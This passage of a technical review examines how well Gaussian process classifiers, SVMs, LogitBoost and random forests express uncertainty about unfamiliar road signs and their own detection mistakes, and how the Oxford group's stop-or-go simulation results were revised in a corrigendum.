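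The linear kernel gives a less reassuring result. The hidden function is then a weighted sum of the features, and only the weights are uncertain. As an input moves away in a fixed direction, the variance grows without limit, but so does the mean. Their growth cancels in the formula, and the probability tends to a constant that depends on how well the training data determine the slope in that direction. If the slope has mean $\bar{w}$ and standard deviation *s*, the limit is

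$$p \to \Phi\left(\frac{\bar{w}}{s}\right)$$

A linear classifier with one feature, no constant term, and a slope with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 gives a probability of 0.92 when the feature equals 1 and 0.97 when it equals 3, and the probability approaches 0.977 farther out. The classifier therefore becomes more confident as the input becomes less familiar. If it used only the mean slope, it would give 0.977 at 1, and at 3 it would leave a chance of error of only about one in a billion. Averaging over possible slopes therefore limits confidence when the kernel is linear. More training data raise that limit by reducing the standard deviation, and halving it to 0.5 moves the limit to 0.99997.

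A linear Gaussian process classifier can make confident mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, and according to the corrigendum, it made some serious ones on a set of car images. According to the 2013 paper, the greater variety of plausible models far from the training data makes predictions there less confident. The derivation supports this, but with a linear kernel the probability may still be well above 0.9.

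These limits describe inputs infinitely far from the training data, but the distances between the Oxford images were bounded. Each of the 200 road sign features was a normalised cross-correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1, so two images could be at most 2√200, or about 28, apart. With a length scale of 1, an image at a distance of 5 from its nearest training example is effectively unrelated to the training data, but with a length scale of 10, its similarity to that example is 0.88 and the classifier treats it as familiar.

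### Why the posterior needs an approximation

The formula with Φ requires a normal distribution for the hidden function's value, but the true posterior is not normal. A training label makes one side of the prior much less probable than the other, which skews the distribution. With several hundred labels, the posterior has no exact formula, so researchers have to approximate it.

Laplace's method, which Williams and Barber used, centres a normal distribution on the most probable set of function values. Kuss and Rasmussen explain that this gives probabilities that are too cautious, because in many dimensions most of a distribution's probability lies away from its peak. The labels rule out much of the prior but leave the peak close to zero, so Laplace's approximation stays too close to zero.

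The Oxford group's standard Gaussian process classifiers used expectation propagation, which represents the effect of each label by a bell-shaped term. The method goes through the training examples one at a time, adjusting each term so that the approximate mean and variance match those produced by the real label, and repeats this until the terms stop changing. Kuss and Rasmussen could not prove that it always converges for this classifier, but they never saw it fail to do so.

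They tested both approximations on images of handwritten threes and fives, using 767 for training and 773 for testing, and compared the results with those of a slow sampling method that becomes exact if it runs long enough. Expectation propagation agreed closely with this reference, while Laplace's method gave probabilities too close to 50%. For one digit, Laplace's method gave a class a probability of about 18% (a normalised entropy of about 0.68), whereas expectation propagation gave it less than 0.1% (about 0.01). In a separate ten-fold comparison on the same digits, the two methods had nearly equal error rates of 2.27% and 2.21%.

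Nickisch and Rasmussen (2008), in *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, later compared more methods and concluded that expectation propagation was almost always the best choice unless computing time was very limited, so the Oxford group's choice was sound. The digit example also shows that high uncertainty can come from a poor approximation. With Laplace's method, the group's Gaussian process classifiers would probably have looked more uncertain about both their mistakes and their correct answers.

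### The informative vector machine

A Gaussian process classifier needs the covariance between every pair of its *N* training examples, which form an *N* × *N* matrix. The 750 examples in the 2016 traffic light experiment give 562,500 entries. Computing time grows with the cube of *N*, so doubling the training set multiplies the time by eight. Grimmett and colleagues found that the Gaussian process classifier needed more memory and running time than any other method they tested.

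The informative vector machine reduces this cost by keeping only some of the training examples, called the active set. It starts with none and repeatedly adds the example that most reduces uncertainty about the hidden function. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of a normal distribution, which depends on the determinant of the covariance matrix Σ. Adding the *j*th example reduces the entropy by

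$$\Delta H_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma_{j-1}| - \tfrac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma_j|$$

If adding a candidate shrinks the determinant to a quarter of its previous value, it reduces the entropy by ½ log₂ 4, or one bit. A near-copy of an example already in the active set would barely change the determinant, so the method does not select it. The Oxford group stopped adding examples when the active set held 40% of the training data. With 750 training examples, the active set holds 300, and its covariance matrix has 90,000 entries, 16% as many as the matrix for all 750.

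The kernel's settings affect which examples are informative, and the best settings depend on which examples are chosen. The software therefore alternated, for a fixed number of rounds, between choosing examples and adjusting the settings. This procedure isn't guaranteed to converge, but the group found that a few rounds were enough.

The informative vector machine still averages over functions, so the group argued that it would keep the full classifier's introspective properties with less computation. They also observed that it grew more confident about both correct and incorrect answers as they enlarged the active set, which makes sense because fewer examples leave more variance in the hidden function. Some of its uncertainty may therefore come from discarded data, which means it can be uncertain about an input that closely resembles a training example outside the active set.

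### Random forests

A random forest also averages over many boundaries. The Oxford version used 500 decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the training examples. The number of features per tree was the square root of the total, about 14 of the 200 for traffic lights. The probability of a class was the share of trees that voted for it.

A Gaussian process classifier weights each function by its probability given the training data, whereas a random forest gives every tree an equal vote. Grimmett and colleagues described the trees as 500 samples from the set of plausible boundaries and suggested that a more sensitive weighting might work better. They therefore placed the forest between the single-boundary classifiers and the Gaussian process.

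LogitBoost usually consists of decision trees too, so the two methods differ in how they combine them. Suppose 350 trees vote for "stop sign" and 150 for "lorries prohibited". The forest averages the votes and gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.70. If LogitBoost had the same votes and gave each a weight of 0.015, the sum would be (350 − 150) × 0.015 = 3 and the probability 0.9975. Passing the sum through a steep sigmoid can hide disagreement among the trees that an average would preserve.

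But averaging votes does not make a forest sensitive to distance, because the output of each tree also stops changing once a feature passes the tree's last threshold for it. If an unfamiliar object has exaggerated stop-sign features, all 500 trees may vote for "stop sign", giving that class a confidence of 1. The forest is uncertain only when its trees disagree. This is likely when an unfamiliar sign shares some features with each class, because different trees then base their votes on different features.

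Trees can also disagree strongly on familiar inputs. In the 2016 detection experiments, the forest's probabilities were usually close to 0.5 even though its labels were often correct, and the group judged it underconfident.

### Is averaging the cause?

The Oxford group concluded in 2016 that Gaussian process classifiers were more introspective because they use the distance between inputs and average over models. The group's experiments don't isolate either factor, and the classifiers also differed in settings, software and calibration.

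An SVM and a Gaussian process classifier could have very different length scales even if both used squared exponential kernels. The group chose the SVM's kernel settings by cross-validation and the Gaussian process's by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training labels averaged over all functions that the prior allows. An image could therefore count as distant under one classifier's kernel but not under the other's.

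Nickisch and Rasmussen show how much these settings matter. As the length scale shrinks towards zero, the classifier treats all examples as unrelated and gives almost every new input a probability of 0.5. A second setting controls the typical size of the hidden function's values. If these values are tiny, every probability is close to 0.5. If they are large, the sigmoid acts almost like a step from 0 to 1. The classifier averages over plausible functions in all these cases, yet it may give probabilities near 0.5 for all inputs or a nearly hard decision for each plausible function.

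Software also had a visible effect. Grimmett and colleagues expected the informative vector machine to be somewhat less introspective than the full Gaussian process classifier because it uses less data, but in many cases it seemed to do better. They attributed this to different software libraries, since the informative vector machine's library probably found better kernel settings. If that is right, the choice of library can outweigh a real difference between two closely related methods. The SVM, LogitBoost and Gaussian process results also came from different libraries, so the differences between them may also partly reflect the software.

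The classifiers differed most plainly in calibration. The SVM's sigmoid was fitted to held-out data, LogitBoost's was fixed, and the Gaussian process classifier produced probabilities directly. Kuss and Rasmussen had earlier shown the effect a badly fitted sigmoid can have by comparing Gaussian process classifiers with SVMs that used Platt's sigmoid and the same type of kernel on six standard datasets. They scored each classifier by the average information, in bits, that its probabilities gave about the true labels. Random guessing scores 0, and perfect predictions on two equally common classes score about 1.

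| Dataset | Gaussian process errors | SVM errors | Gaussian process information | SVM information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 7.99% | 5.69% | 0.661 | 0.681 |
| Wisconsin breast cancer | 3.21% | 3.21% | 0.805 | 0.795 |
| Pima diabetes | 22.63% | 23.01% | 0.253 | 0.232 |
| Crabs | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.908 | 0.047 |
| Sonar | 13.85% | 11.14% | 0.537 | 0.567 |
| Digits 3 and 5 | 2.21% | 2.01% | 0.902 | 0.918 |

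Each method gave more information than the other on three datasets, and wherever the SVM was ahead it also made fewer errors. The large difference was on the crab dataset, where the task was to tell a crab's sex from its measurements. Both methods were wrong 2% of the time, but the SVM was so confident in some of its mistakes that its information score fell almost to zero. Kuss and Rasmussen explain that the held-out data can contain too few errors to fit the sigmoid well. The Oxford road signs were also easy to separate, so the Oxford SVMs could have had the same problem. But Kuss and Rasmussen tested on random subsets of each dataset, so their results are weak evidence about unfamiliar kinds of object.

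The Oxford group later found a fault in how it had calibrated its SVMs. Because of limits in the fitting procedure, the SVMs never gave a probability between about one in a million and 0.0025. The procedure pushed some values in that range below one in a million, which made the SVMs look more confident in some of their mistakes than they should have. In a corrigendum, the group listed calibration and the choice of kernel among the effects that its experiments had not controlled for.

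Grimmett and colleagues also cited a rival explanation by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), who linked poor probabilities to the way SVMs maximise the margin. They found that SVMs performed well after an additional calibration step. Calibration helps with familiar inputs because held-out examples show how often each score is right. It helps less with unfamiliar inputs because the held-out examples come from the same classes as the training data, so a sigmoid fitted to stop signs and lorry signs contains no information about roadworks signs.

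In 2016 the group also questioned whether distance after the kernel's transformation is a sensible measure of uncertainty, since inputs that are close in the original features need not stay close. This worry doesn't apply to the squared exponential kernel, because similarity always falls as the original distance grows. The features are a more basic concern, because if the 200 template matches are nearly the same for two different signs, no kernel can separate them, and averaging over functions won't show that one of the signs is new.

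The best evidence that averaging matters comes from comparing the two linear classifiers, because neither one's predicted probability returns to 0.5 far from the data. In 2013, the linear Gaussian process classifier was on average more uncertain than the linear SVM about all five kinds of unfamiliar sign, as expected if its confidence has a ceiling. But the two classifiers also differed in settings, software and calibration.

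A direct test would compute probabilities from one trained Gaussian process classifier in two ways, once with the averaged probability Φ(*μ*/√(1 + *σ*²)) and once with Φ(*μ*), which ignores the variance. The kernel, settings, software and labels at a threshold of 0.5 would be identical. Neither Oxford paper reports this comparison. The formulas suggest that, however far the input is from the training data, the two probabilities would still differ somewhat with a linear kernel, while with a squared exponential kernel the difference would vanish at large distances.

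## How uncertain were the classifiers about unseen objects and their own mistakes?

Grimmett and colleagues ran two kinds of experiment without having to decide how bad each mistake would be. In one, they showed the classifiers kinds of road sign that were missing from the training set, so every label the classifiers gave was wrong. In the other, they had the classifiers look for traffic lights, and later for pedestrians and cars, and compared how uncertain the classifiers were when they were right and when they were wrong.

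### Unfamiliar road signs

The signs came from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has 51,840 images in 43 classes (Stallkamp et al., 2012). The Oxford group arbitrarily chose two classes, stop signs and signs that prohibit lorries. It trained each classifier on 200 images per class, then tested it on another 200 per class to check that it worked. The classifiers made only a few errors in 2013. In 2016, when the group added the informative vector machine and the random forest, all seven classifiers labelled all 400 test images correctly.

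The group then tested the classifiers on five other kinds of sign: roadworks ahead, keep left, right ahead, yield and a speed limit. In 2013 it retrained the classifiers on 400 images per class before this test, and ran the test ten times. In 2016 it kept to 200 images per class and ran the test forty times. Each run used a new random set of templates and a new sample of images. The table shows each classifier's lowest and highest average normalised entropy across the five kinds of sign.

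| Classifier | 2013 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, squared exponential kernel | 0.259–0.804 | 0.546–0.934 |
| Gaussian process, linear kernel | 0.155–0.811 | 0.569–0.925 |
| Informative vector machine | not tested | 0.539–0.931 |
| SVM, squared exponential kernel | 0.255–0.335 | 0.407–0.641 |
| SVM, linear kernel | 0.043–0.642 | 0.177–0.705 |
| LogitBoost | 0.007–0.021 | 0.008–0.059 |
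| Random forest | not tested | 0.394–0.904 |

LogitBoost was almost certain of its labels for signs it had never seen. Its highest average entropy, 0.059, corresponds to a probability of 0.993 for a wrong label. The highest average entropy for the Gaussian process classifier with a squared exponential kernel, 0.934, corresponds to a probability of only 0.65. The random forest was usually about as uncertain as the Gaussian process classifiers, but for one kind of sign its average entropy was slightly below that of the SVM with a squared exponential kernel.

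The Gaussian process classifiers differed more consistently from the SVMs in 2016 than in 2013. In 2016, all three Gaussian process methods were more uncertain on average than both SVMs about every kind of sign. In 2013, the linear Gaussian process classifier was less uncertain than the SVM with a squared exponential kernel about three of the five kinds (0.155 versus 0.255 for one of them). For those three kinds, the choice of kernel mattered more than whether the classifier averaged over many boundaries.

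All the classifiers were more uncertain in 2016, and the smaller training set is a likely reason. The entropy of the Gaussian process classifier with a squared exponential kernel, averaged over the five kinds of sign, rose from 0.56 to 0.72. This rise is expected, because the classifier averages over plausible boundaries and fewer examples leave more boundaries plausible. But the entropy of the SVM with the same kernel rose more, from 0.30 to 0.51, although an SVM uses only one boundary. Neither paper discusses the change, and the group had also altered other details, such as the number of cross-validation folds.

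The 2016 paper reports standard errors of up to 0.239 for these averages, which cannot be right. An average entropy lies between 0 and 1, so its standard error over forty runs can be at most about 0.08. The published figures are probably standard deviations between runs. If so, the true standard errors are about six times smaller, and even the smallest gap between a Gaussian process classifier and an SVM with the same type of kernel is more than three standard errors.

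Read this way, the figures also show how much classifiers of the same type can differ after training. For one kind of sign, the linear SVM had an average entropy of 0.494 and a standard deviation of 0.239 between runs, so SVMs trained on different samples could easily have averages of 0.25 and 0.73. Grimmett and colleagues asked whether one SVM could be more introspective than another, and said they expected introspection to be a property of the classifier type. Their averages support this for LogitBoost, which was confident every time, but much less for the linear SVM.

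### The sign that looked familiar

The classifiers were most confident about the 70 km/h speed limit. The group suggested that this sign was too similar to the one prohibiting lorries. Both are white discs with a red border and a dark symbol, so many of the 200 stored patches match them about equally well.

Averaging over plausible boundaries helps little when a sign has nearly the same features as a lorry sign, because those boundaries give it the same wrong label. In 2013, the Gaussian process classifier with a squared exponential kernel had an average entropy of 0.259 on one kind of sign, barely above the 0.255 of the corresponding SVM. Both values correspond to a probability of about 0.96 for a wrong label.

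Grimmett and colleagues admitted that they could not rule out such cases. They could only hope that a kernel that separates the two training classes also puts other classes far from both. Nothing in the training ensures this. The software chooses kernel settings that work well for stop signs and lorry signs. Neither training class contains numbers, so the settings can work well even if they don't distinguish a lorry symbol from a number.

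The problem could be worse in a working system. A car that drives in Germany needs to know dozens of signs rather than two, and the more signs its classifier knows, the more likely it is that one of them resembles any new sign. But having more classes also gives a classifier more ways to divide its probability when it is unsure, so the two-class results don't show whether uncertainty would be higher or lower overall.

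### What an average entropy leaves out

A robot needs an entropy threshold that separates unfamiliar signs from familiar ones, and a high average entropy does not guarantee that one exists. Suppose the robot asks for help whenever normalised entropy exceeds 0.5, as in the earlier worked example. With the 2013 Gaussian process classifier and its squared exponential kernel, it would ask about most signs of the two kinds with averages of 0.723 and 0.804, roughly half the signs of the two kinds with averages near 0.5, and very few of the kind with an average of 0.259. With the corresponding SVM, it would hardly ever ask for help.

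But the threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary. If the SVM's entropies for stop signs and lorry signs were nearly all below 0.2, a threshold of 0.2 would catch most of the unfamiliar signs, whose entropies clustered around 0.3. The SVM would then do better than the Gaussian process classifier on the kind of sign for which both averaged around 0.26. The SVM's entropies for that kind of sign had a standard deviation of only 0.027, compared with 0.116 for the Gaussian process classifier, many of whose entropies would fall below 0.2.

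Whether such a threshold works depends on the entropies for familiar signs. The 2016 paper plots these and describes all the classifiers as confident about the two training classes, but neither paper measures how well any threshold would separate familiar from unfamiliar signs. The experiment therefore shows that an SVM or LogitBoost gives a wrong label too high a probability when tested on a new kind of sign, but it doesn't establish whether a robot could detect new signs from their output.

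Average entropy can also obscure large differences between individual signs. In 2013 the linear SVM had an average entropy of 0.642 for one kind of sign, not far below the Gaussian process classifiers. Its standard deviation was 0.294, so it was very uncertain about some of these signs but quite confident about others, and the average would not help a car that encountered one of the latter.

The number of physical signs was also much smaller than the number of images. Stallkamp et al. (2011) recorded each sign as a car drove past it and kept 30 images, equally spaced through the sequence. The Oxford group's 420 images of lorry signs therefore show about 14 physical signs, and its 298 images of "keep left" signs show about ten. The group used different physical traffic lights for training and testing, but neither paper mentions doing the same for road signs. If it drew the images at random,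 nearly every lorry sign in the test set also appeared in the training set, photographed from a different distance, which would make perfect accuracy easier to reach. With so few signs, the forty repetitions mostly reshuffled the same ones, so agreement between runs is weak evidence about performance on other signs.

### Looking for traffic lights, pedestrians and cars

In a detection task, a classifier separates one kind of object, such as traffic lights, from a background class containing everything else. No class is strictly unseen, but a few hundred background patches cannot represent a whole city. The group expected many mistakes to come from things missing from those patches.

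The 2013 experiment used only video of traffic lights in central Paris. The group left out yellow lights, partly hidden lights and ambiguous cases such as blurred images, and took background patches of random size from random places in the same video. In 2016 it added two more datasets. The carmaker Daimler's has more than 50,000 greyscale images of pedestrians, and KITTI has about 7,400 colour images taken from a car in a German city, with up to 15 labelled vehicles in each.

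Pedestrians and cars vary too much in appearance for template matching to work well, so the group used histograms of oriented gradients for them. This method divides an image into small cells and records the direction and strength of brightness changes in each cell.

| Experiment | Training windows (object / background) | Test windows (object / background) | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights, 2013 | 500 / 500 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 200 |
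| Traffic lights, 2016 | 250 / 500 | 1,000 / 2,500 | 200 |
| Pedestrians, 2016 | 250 / 500 | 8,000 / 16,000 | 950 |
| Cars, 2016 | 200 / 500 | 2,000 / 5,000 | 198 |

The group kept the training sets small because, with more training data, the rare and serious errors it wanted to study would have been too few. This choice also affects the comparison, since a Gaussian process classifier is most cautious when it has few examples. With tens of thousands of training images, its uncertainty might have been closer to that of the SVM.

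The group compared accuracy using the F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only if both precision *P* and recall *R* are high. The 2016 scores were as follows.

| Classifier | Traffic lights | Pedestrians | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, squared exponential kernel | 0.950 | 0.913 | 0.790 |
| Gaussian process, linear kernel | 0.941 | 0.914 | 0.758 |
| Informative vector machine | 0.954 | 0.911 | 0.790 |
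| SVM, squared exponential kernel | 0.956 | 0.912 | 0.790 |
| SVM, linear kernel | 0.938 | 0.903 | 0.757 |
| LogitBoost | 0.942 | 0.869 | 0.747 |
| Random forest | 0.946 | 0.744 | 0.682 |

The SVM and the Gaussian process classifier with squared exponential kernels make almost the same number of errors on pedestrians and cars. This removes a doubt about the 2013 results, in which the Gaussian process classifiers made somewhat more errors, so some of their greater uncertainty was justified. If two classifiers make about the same number of errors and one is much more confident, they cannot both be well calibrated.

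The random forest doesn't fit the group's description of the classifiers as commensurate. On the pedestrian images, its precision was 0.984 but its recall was only 0.598, so it missed about 3,200 of the 8,000 pedestrians. The informative vector machine missed about 1,000.

### Accepting only the confident answers

The group then examined what would happen if a robot accepted only answers below some entropy threshold. For each classifier, it plotted separate curves for the correct detections, correct rejections, false alarms and misses among the accepted answers as the threshold rose from 0 to 1. At a threshold of 1 the robot accepts everything, so each curve ends at the total for that outcome. Ideally, the curves for correct answers rise steeply at low thresholds, and those for mistakes stay near zero until the threshold is almost 1.

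None of the classifiers combined low entropy on correct answers with high entropy on mistakes. The SVMs and LogitBoost accumulated both correct answers and mistakes at low entropy. The Gaussian process classifiers made most of their mistakes at high entropy. The three versions behaved very similarly on traffic lights and pedestrians. In one image from 2013, all five classifiers labelled a Paris traffic light as background. Both Gaussian process classifiers were fairly uncertain about that label, while the SVMs and LogitBoost were confident.

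However, the Gaussian process classifiers were also less certain about many correct answers. A robot using one would ask for help or take another look more often, including when its first answer was right. Grimmett and colleagues thought the benefit outweighed this drawback. Their first priority was avoiding confident mistakes, and they regarded more confident correct answers as a further improvement that makes a classifier more useful.

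Triebel and colleagues quantified the trade-off for traffic lights. They trained informative vector machines on 550 windows and tested them on 11,000, of which about 1,000 showed a traffic light. With an active set of 20% of the training data and a threshold of 0.5, the robot would accept about 6,000 correct answers and fewer than ten wrong ones, an error rate below 0.2%. But it would leave nearly 5,000 windows undecided. Even if these included every traffic light, about 4,000 would be background.

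The 6,000 correct answers are also less impressive than they seem, because a program that called every window "background" would get 10,000 right. In a related experiment with the same size and mix of training data, the group looked at the classifier's 27 most certain and 27 least certain answers. The most certain were all background, mostly plain surfaces such as tarmac, and the least certain were all traffic lights. A robot with this classifier might classify the easy background patches by itself and ask about the lights, which is safe but leaves much of the important work to someone else.

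The informative vector machine becomes more confident when the user lets it keep more of the training data in its active set, so the robot would accept more answers at the same threshold. Confidence increased only slightly once the active set exceeded 60% of the training data, and beyond that point the classifier behaved much like a full Gaussian process classifier.

### The random forest's caution

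In the detection tests, the random forest was underconfident for all four outcomes on all three data sets, but on the road signs it was confident about the two familiar classes and usually uncertain about the others. A likely reason for the difference is that its trees agree when two classes are easy to separate, but often disagree about cars or pedestrians after training on only 200 or 250 examples.

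The group also measured what share of each classifier's mistakes fell within a window around a probability of 0.5, and widened the window in steps until it covered all probabilities. A good classifier should have most of its mistakes in a narrow window. The forest came close to the ideal on all three data sets. But this measure includes only mistakes, so a classifier that gave every image a probability close to 0.5 would score very well but be useless to a robot. The group recognised this problem and suggested that the forest was "perhaps introspective" but less useful than a classifier that is also confident when it is right.

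A forest's output can be informative even when its entropy is high. If a forest gave all its correct labels a probability of 0.65 and all its wrong ones 0.55, the entropies would be 0.93 and 0.99. These would look almost the same on the group's plots, but an entropy threshold of 0.95 would separate the correct labels from the wrong ones perfectly.

### Lower confidence or better ranking?

The same reasoning applies to comparing Gaussian process classifiers with SVMs. Suppose the two rank a set of answers in the same order, but the SVM's entropies are all half as large. The SVM's curves would look much worse, because it would accept as many mistakes at a threshold of 0.4 as the Gaussian process classifier accepts at 0.8. But a robot could get identical results from the SVM by halving the threshold.

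The difference in scale matters if the robot calculates its threshold from the penalties, as in Chow's rule, and assumes the probabilities are accurate. The curves are good evidence that such a robot would accept more mistakes with an SVM or LogitBoost. A fairer test of ranking would set each classifier's threshold so that all accept the same number of correct answers, and then count the mistakes each accepts. This comparison could be made from the published curves, but the group compared the classifiers at equal entropies.

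The precision–recall curves are indirect evidence of this uncertainty. A robot that accepts the label "traffic light" only when its probability is above 0.89 accepts exactly the windows that count as detections on a precision–recall curve at a threshold of 0.89. The curve therefore shows how well a classifier ranks its correct detections above its false alarms. At thresholds below 0.5, it also shows how well the classifier ranks correct "background" labels above mistaken ones, since it shows how many false alarms a robot must tolerate to recover the lights it missed. If two classifiers have the same curve and the robot accepts equally many correct answers for each label from both, it also accepts equally many mistakes from both.

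Grimmett and colleagues described the precision–recall curves as similar for all the classifiers. To the extent that they are, the difference in entropy must come mostly from the scale of the probabilities, and only a little from better ranking. Consistent with this, in their corrigendum they call the Gaussian process classifiers only "slightly more introspective than the SVMs" and attribute this to the SVMs' overconfidence.

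However, a few very confident mistakes can be hard to see on a precision–recall curve. Five badly misjudged traffic lights out of 1,000 change the recall by only 0.005, too little to show on a plot. The 2016 traffic light test also produced few false alarms, from none for the random forest to about 31 for the linear SVM, so a handful of windows could change the shape of its curves at low entropy. Yet a few confident mistakes can cause most of the harm when each one is extremely serious.

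## Did more introspective classifiers make safer decisions?

In 2016, Grimmett and colleagues reported that more introspective classifiers made safer decisions. In their simulation of a robot deciding whether to stop or go, the classifiers that average over many boundaries seemed to avoid the worst mistakes that the SVMs and LogitBoost made. After finding the fault in its SVM calibration, the group repeated the experiment and withdrew the claim in a corrigendum.

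### The stop-or-go rule

The simulated robot can stop or go, and an object such as a pedestrian may or may not be in its way. A correct decision costs nothing. Stopping when the path is clear costs 1, for the delay. Going when an object is there costs *C*, for the collision or the red light. If the classifier gives the object a probability of *q*, the expected costs are

$$L(\text{go}) = qC, \qquad L(\text{stop}) = 1 - q$$

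The robot takes the action with the lower expected cost, so it goes only when

$$qC < 1 - q \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q < \frac{1}{1+C}$$

When *C* is 1, this threshold is 0.5 and the robot follows the more probable label. The threshold falls to 0.25 when *C* is 3, 0.01 when *C* is 99, and about one in ten million when *C* is 10 million. Suppose *q* is 0.02. If *C* is 10, the expected loss is 0.2 for going and 0.98 for stopping, so the robot goes. If *C* is 100, the expected loss for going rises to 2, so the robot stops.

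Chow's rule lets a machine decline to answer, but this robot must either drive or stop, and stopping is the cautious choice. As *C* rises, the robot stops for less and less probable objects. If the classifier gives an object probability *q*, the robot will drive into it only while *C* is below (1 − *q*)/*q*. That limit is 1.5 if *q* is 0.4 and 999 if *q* is 0.001. If *q* is one in 100 million, the robot still drives when *C* is 10 million. An introspective classifier should therefore do well, because it gives most of the objects it misses probabilities near 0.5, and the robot starts stopping for those while *C* is still low.

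Which mistake is worse depends on the application. For automatic emergency braking in a car with a human driver, the group considered a needless emergency stop worse than a missed chance to brake. It advised developers to give each mistake a cost that reflects its real consequences instead of adjusting the costs until the robot behaves as they want, since costs are usually easier to quantify than a probability threshold.

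Grimmett and colleagues also argued that no choice of costs can make up for poor probabilities. This claim is too strong if only the scale of the probabilities is wrong, because a threshold found by testing would correct the decisions.

### The 2016 experiment

The group applied this rule to the classifiers it had trained to detect traffic lights, pedestrians and cars. It kept the cost of a false alarm at 1 and raised *C* from 1 to 10 million. At each value it counted the correct decisions and added up the costs. The simulated robot decided on each test window separately and could not take a second look.

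A robot that always stops is a useful benchmark. It never hits anything, and it incurs a penalty of 1 for each background window, whatever the value of *C*. Its total penalty is 2,500 for the traffic lights, 16,000 for the pedestrians and 5,000 for the cars. When *C* is 100,000, the penalty for missing a single pedestrian is about six times the pedestrian benchmark. With accurate probabilities, the stop-or-go rule should on average do no worse than always stopping, because the robot goes only when going has the lower expected penalty. If a classifier's total is far above the benchmark, always stopping would be better than using the classifier.

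The article opens with a chart of "catastrophic decisions". The linear SVM made 44, the SVM with a squared exponential kernel 17 and LogitBoost 10. The two Gaussian process classifiers, the informative vector machine and the random forest made none. The chart has no caption in the group's online copy, so it does not give the data set or the value of *C*.

The chart fitted the group's theory well, since the three classifiers that made catastrophic decisions each use one boundary, while the other four average over many. The group concluded that model-averaging classifiers "will cause fewer catastrophic accidents despite appearing worse in terms of F-measure". Surprisingly, the linear SVM made more than four times as many catastrophic decisions as LogitBoost, which had been by far the most confident classifier on unfamiliar road signs.

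### A gap in the SVMs' probabilities

The corrigendum is undated but cites the article's publication in June 2016. It attributes part of the SVMs' poor results to the gap in their probabilities between about one in a million and 0.0025. The calibration had pushed some values from this gap to below about one in a million.

The robot's threshold is a probability of 0.0025 when *C* is 399. At lower values of *C* the gap does no harm, because the robot goes whether an object's probability is 0.001 or one in a million. But as *C* rises from 399 to about a million, which is nearly half of the experiment's logarithmic scale, the threshold stays inside the gap and none of the SVM's decisions change. The number of correct decisions therefore stayed flat, while the total cost rose rapidly because the robot kept missing the same objects and the penalty for each miss grew.

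Suppose an SVM should have given ten missed pedestrians a probability of 0.001 each. With those probabilities, the robot would stop for all of them once *C* passed 999, so their total loss could never exceed 9,990. If the fault moves the probabilities below one in a million, the robot still misses all ten when *C* is a million, for a total loss of 10 million. Precision and recall at a threshold of 0.5 are the same in both cases.

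The random forest has a similar gap, which neither the article nor the corrigendum discusses. Its probability is the share of 500 trees that vote for an object, so the smallest value above zero is 0.002. Once *C* passes 499, the robot drives on only if no tree votes for an object, and raising *C* further changes nothing. If all 500 trees missed a pedestrian, the robot would drive on however high *C* was. The forest probably avoided this failure because its trees seldom agreed so completely.

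### The repeated experiment

The group changed the limits, ran the experiment again and averaged the results over ten runs. The SVMs' confident decisions improved, especially with the squared exponential kernel, but Grimmett and colleagues still found serious mistakes:

- On traffic lights, the linear SVM did better than before but still cost more than every other classifier except LogitBoost.
- On pedestrians, both SVMs still made bad decisions, though less catastrophic ones than in the original article.
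- On cars, the linear SVM made the same bad decisions as before, and the linear Gaussian process classifier made some catastrophic ones.

The group found the linear Gaussian process classifier's mistakes only because it included more runs. The mistakes are not surprising in theory, since with a linear kernel the probability need not return to 0.5 far from the training data. But they contradict the simple division in the original chart, because this classifier averages over many boundaries.

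According to the corrigendum, each of the "three linear classifiers" (the third is presumably LogitBoost) made catastrophic decisions on at least one data set, so the choice of kernel may have mattered as much as averaging. The results still somewhat favour the Gaussian process methods, which made poor high-confidence decisions only on the cars, whereas the linear SVM did badly on all three data sets.

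The random forest avoided high-cost errors, but only by being uncertain about every decision. The corrigendum nevertheless concludes that no real classifier could consistently avoid catastrophic outcomes on all three data sets. The group apparently did not count this as a success, which is reasonable because a robot that always stops would also avoid these outcomes.

The corrigendum lists the opening chart among the results affected by the fault but gives no new counts to replace 44, 17 and 10. Its revised conclusion is that introspection is crucial in decision making and that the classifiers do differ in it, but that the differences in this experiment were "not sufficient to consistently affect their decision-making abilities". The group suggested that calibration and the choice of kernel might have contributed to this result.

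Grimmett and colleagues also stated that the fault did not affect their earlier results, and a calculation supports this. A probability of 0.0025 has a normalised entropy of 0.025, and smaller probabilities have less. Moving a value within or out of the gap therefore changes its entropy by at most about 0.025, which is too little to alter the comparisons on unfamiliar road signs or the curves of accepted and rejected answers, where the classifiers often differed by several tenths.

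### Two simulated classifiers

The claim that introspection is crucial rests on simulations of the corrigendum's two idealised classifiers, both wrong 25% of the time. The "uniform" classifier errs equally often at every probability, while the "optimal" one errs only near 0.5. For each, the group drew 2,000 simulated outputs for windows with an object and 5,000 for windows without one, as in the car experiment, and repeated this ten times.

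Suppose that simple versions of both classifiers spread their outputs evenly between 0 and 1 on a balanced test set. The uniform classifier is wrong a quarter of the time at every value. The optimal one is always right below 0.25 and above 0.75, and wrong half the time in between. With 2,000 objects and 5,000 background windows, the expected total costs are as follows.

| Cost of a missed object (*C*) | Uniform | Optimal | Always stopping |
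|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,750 | 1,750 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 3,875 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| 99 | 5,915 | 4,900 | 5,000 |
| 10 million | about 6,000 | about 5,000 | 5,000 |

The two classifiers have the same total cost when *C* is 1, because the robot then follows the more probable label and both are wrong equally often. At any higher *C*, the optimal classifier has the lower total. In this version it never misses an object once *C* reaches 3, because it never gives a real object a probability below 0.25. In the group's simulation, too, the optimal classifier's total was never higher than the uniform one's, and it levelled off at the cost of stopping for every background window.

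In this example, the uniform classifier is worse than always stopping when *C* is 99. The optimal one is only 2% better than always stopping, because few of its outputs for clear windows are below the threshold of 0.01. To be useful when *C* is high, a classifier must be extremely confident about most clear windows and uncertain about the objects it misses.

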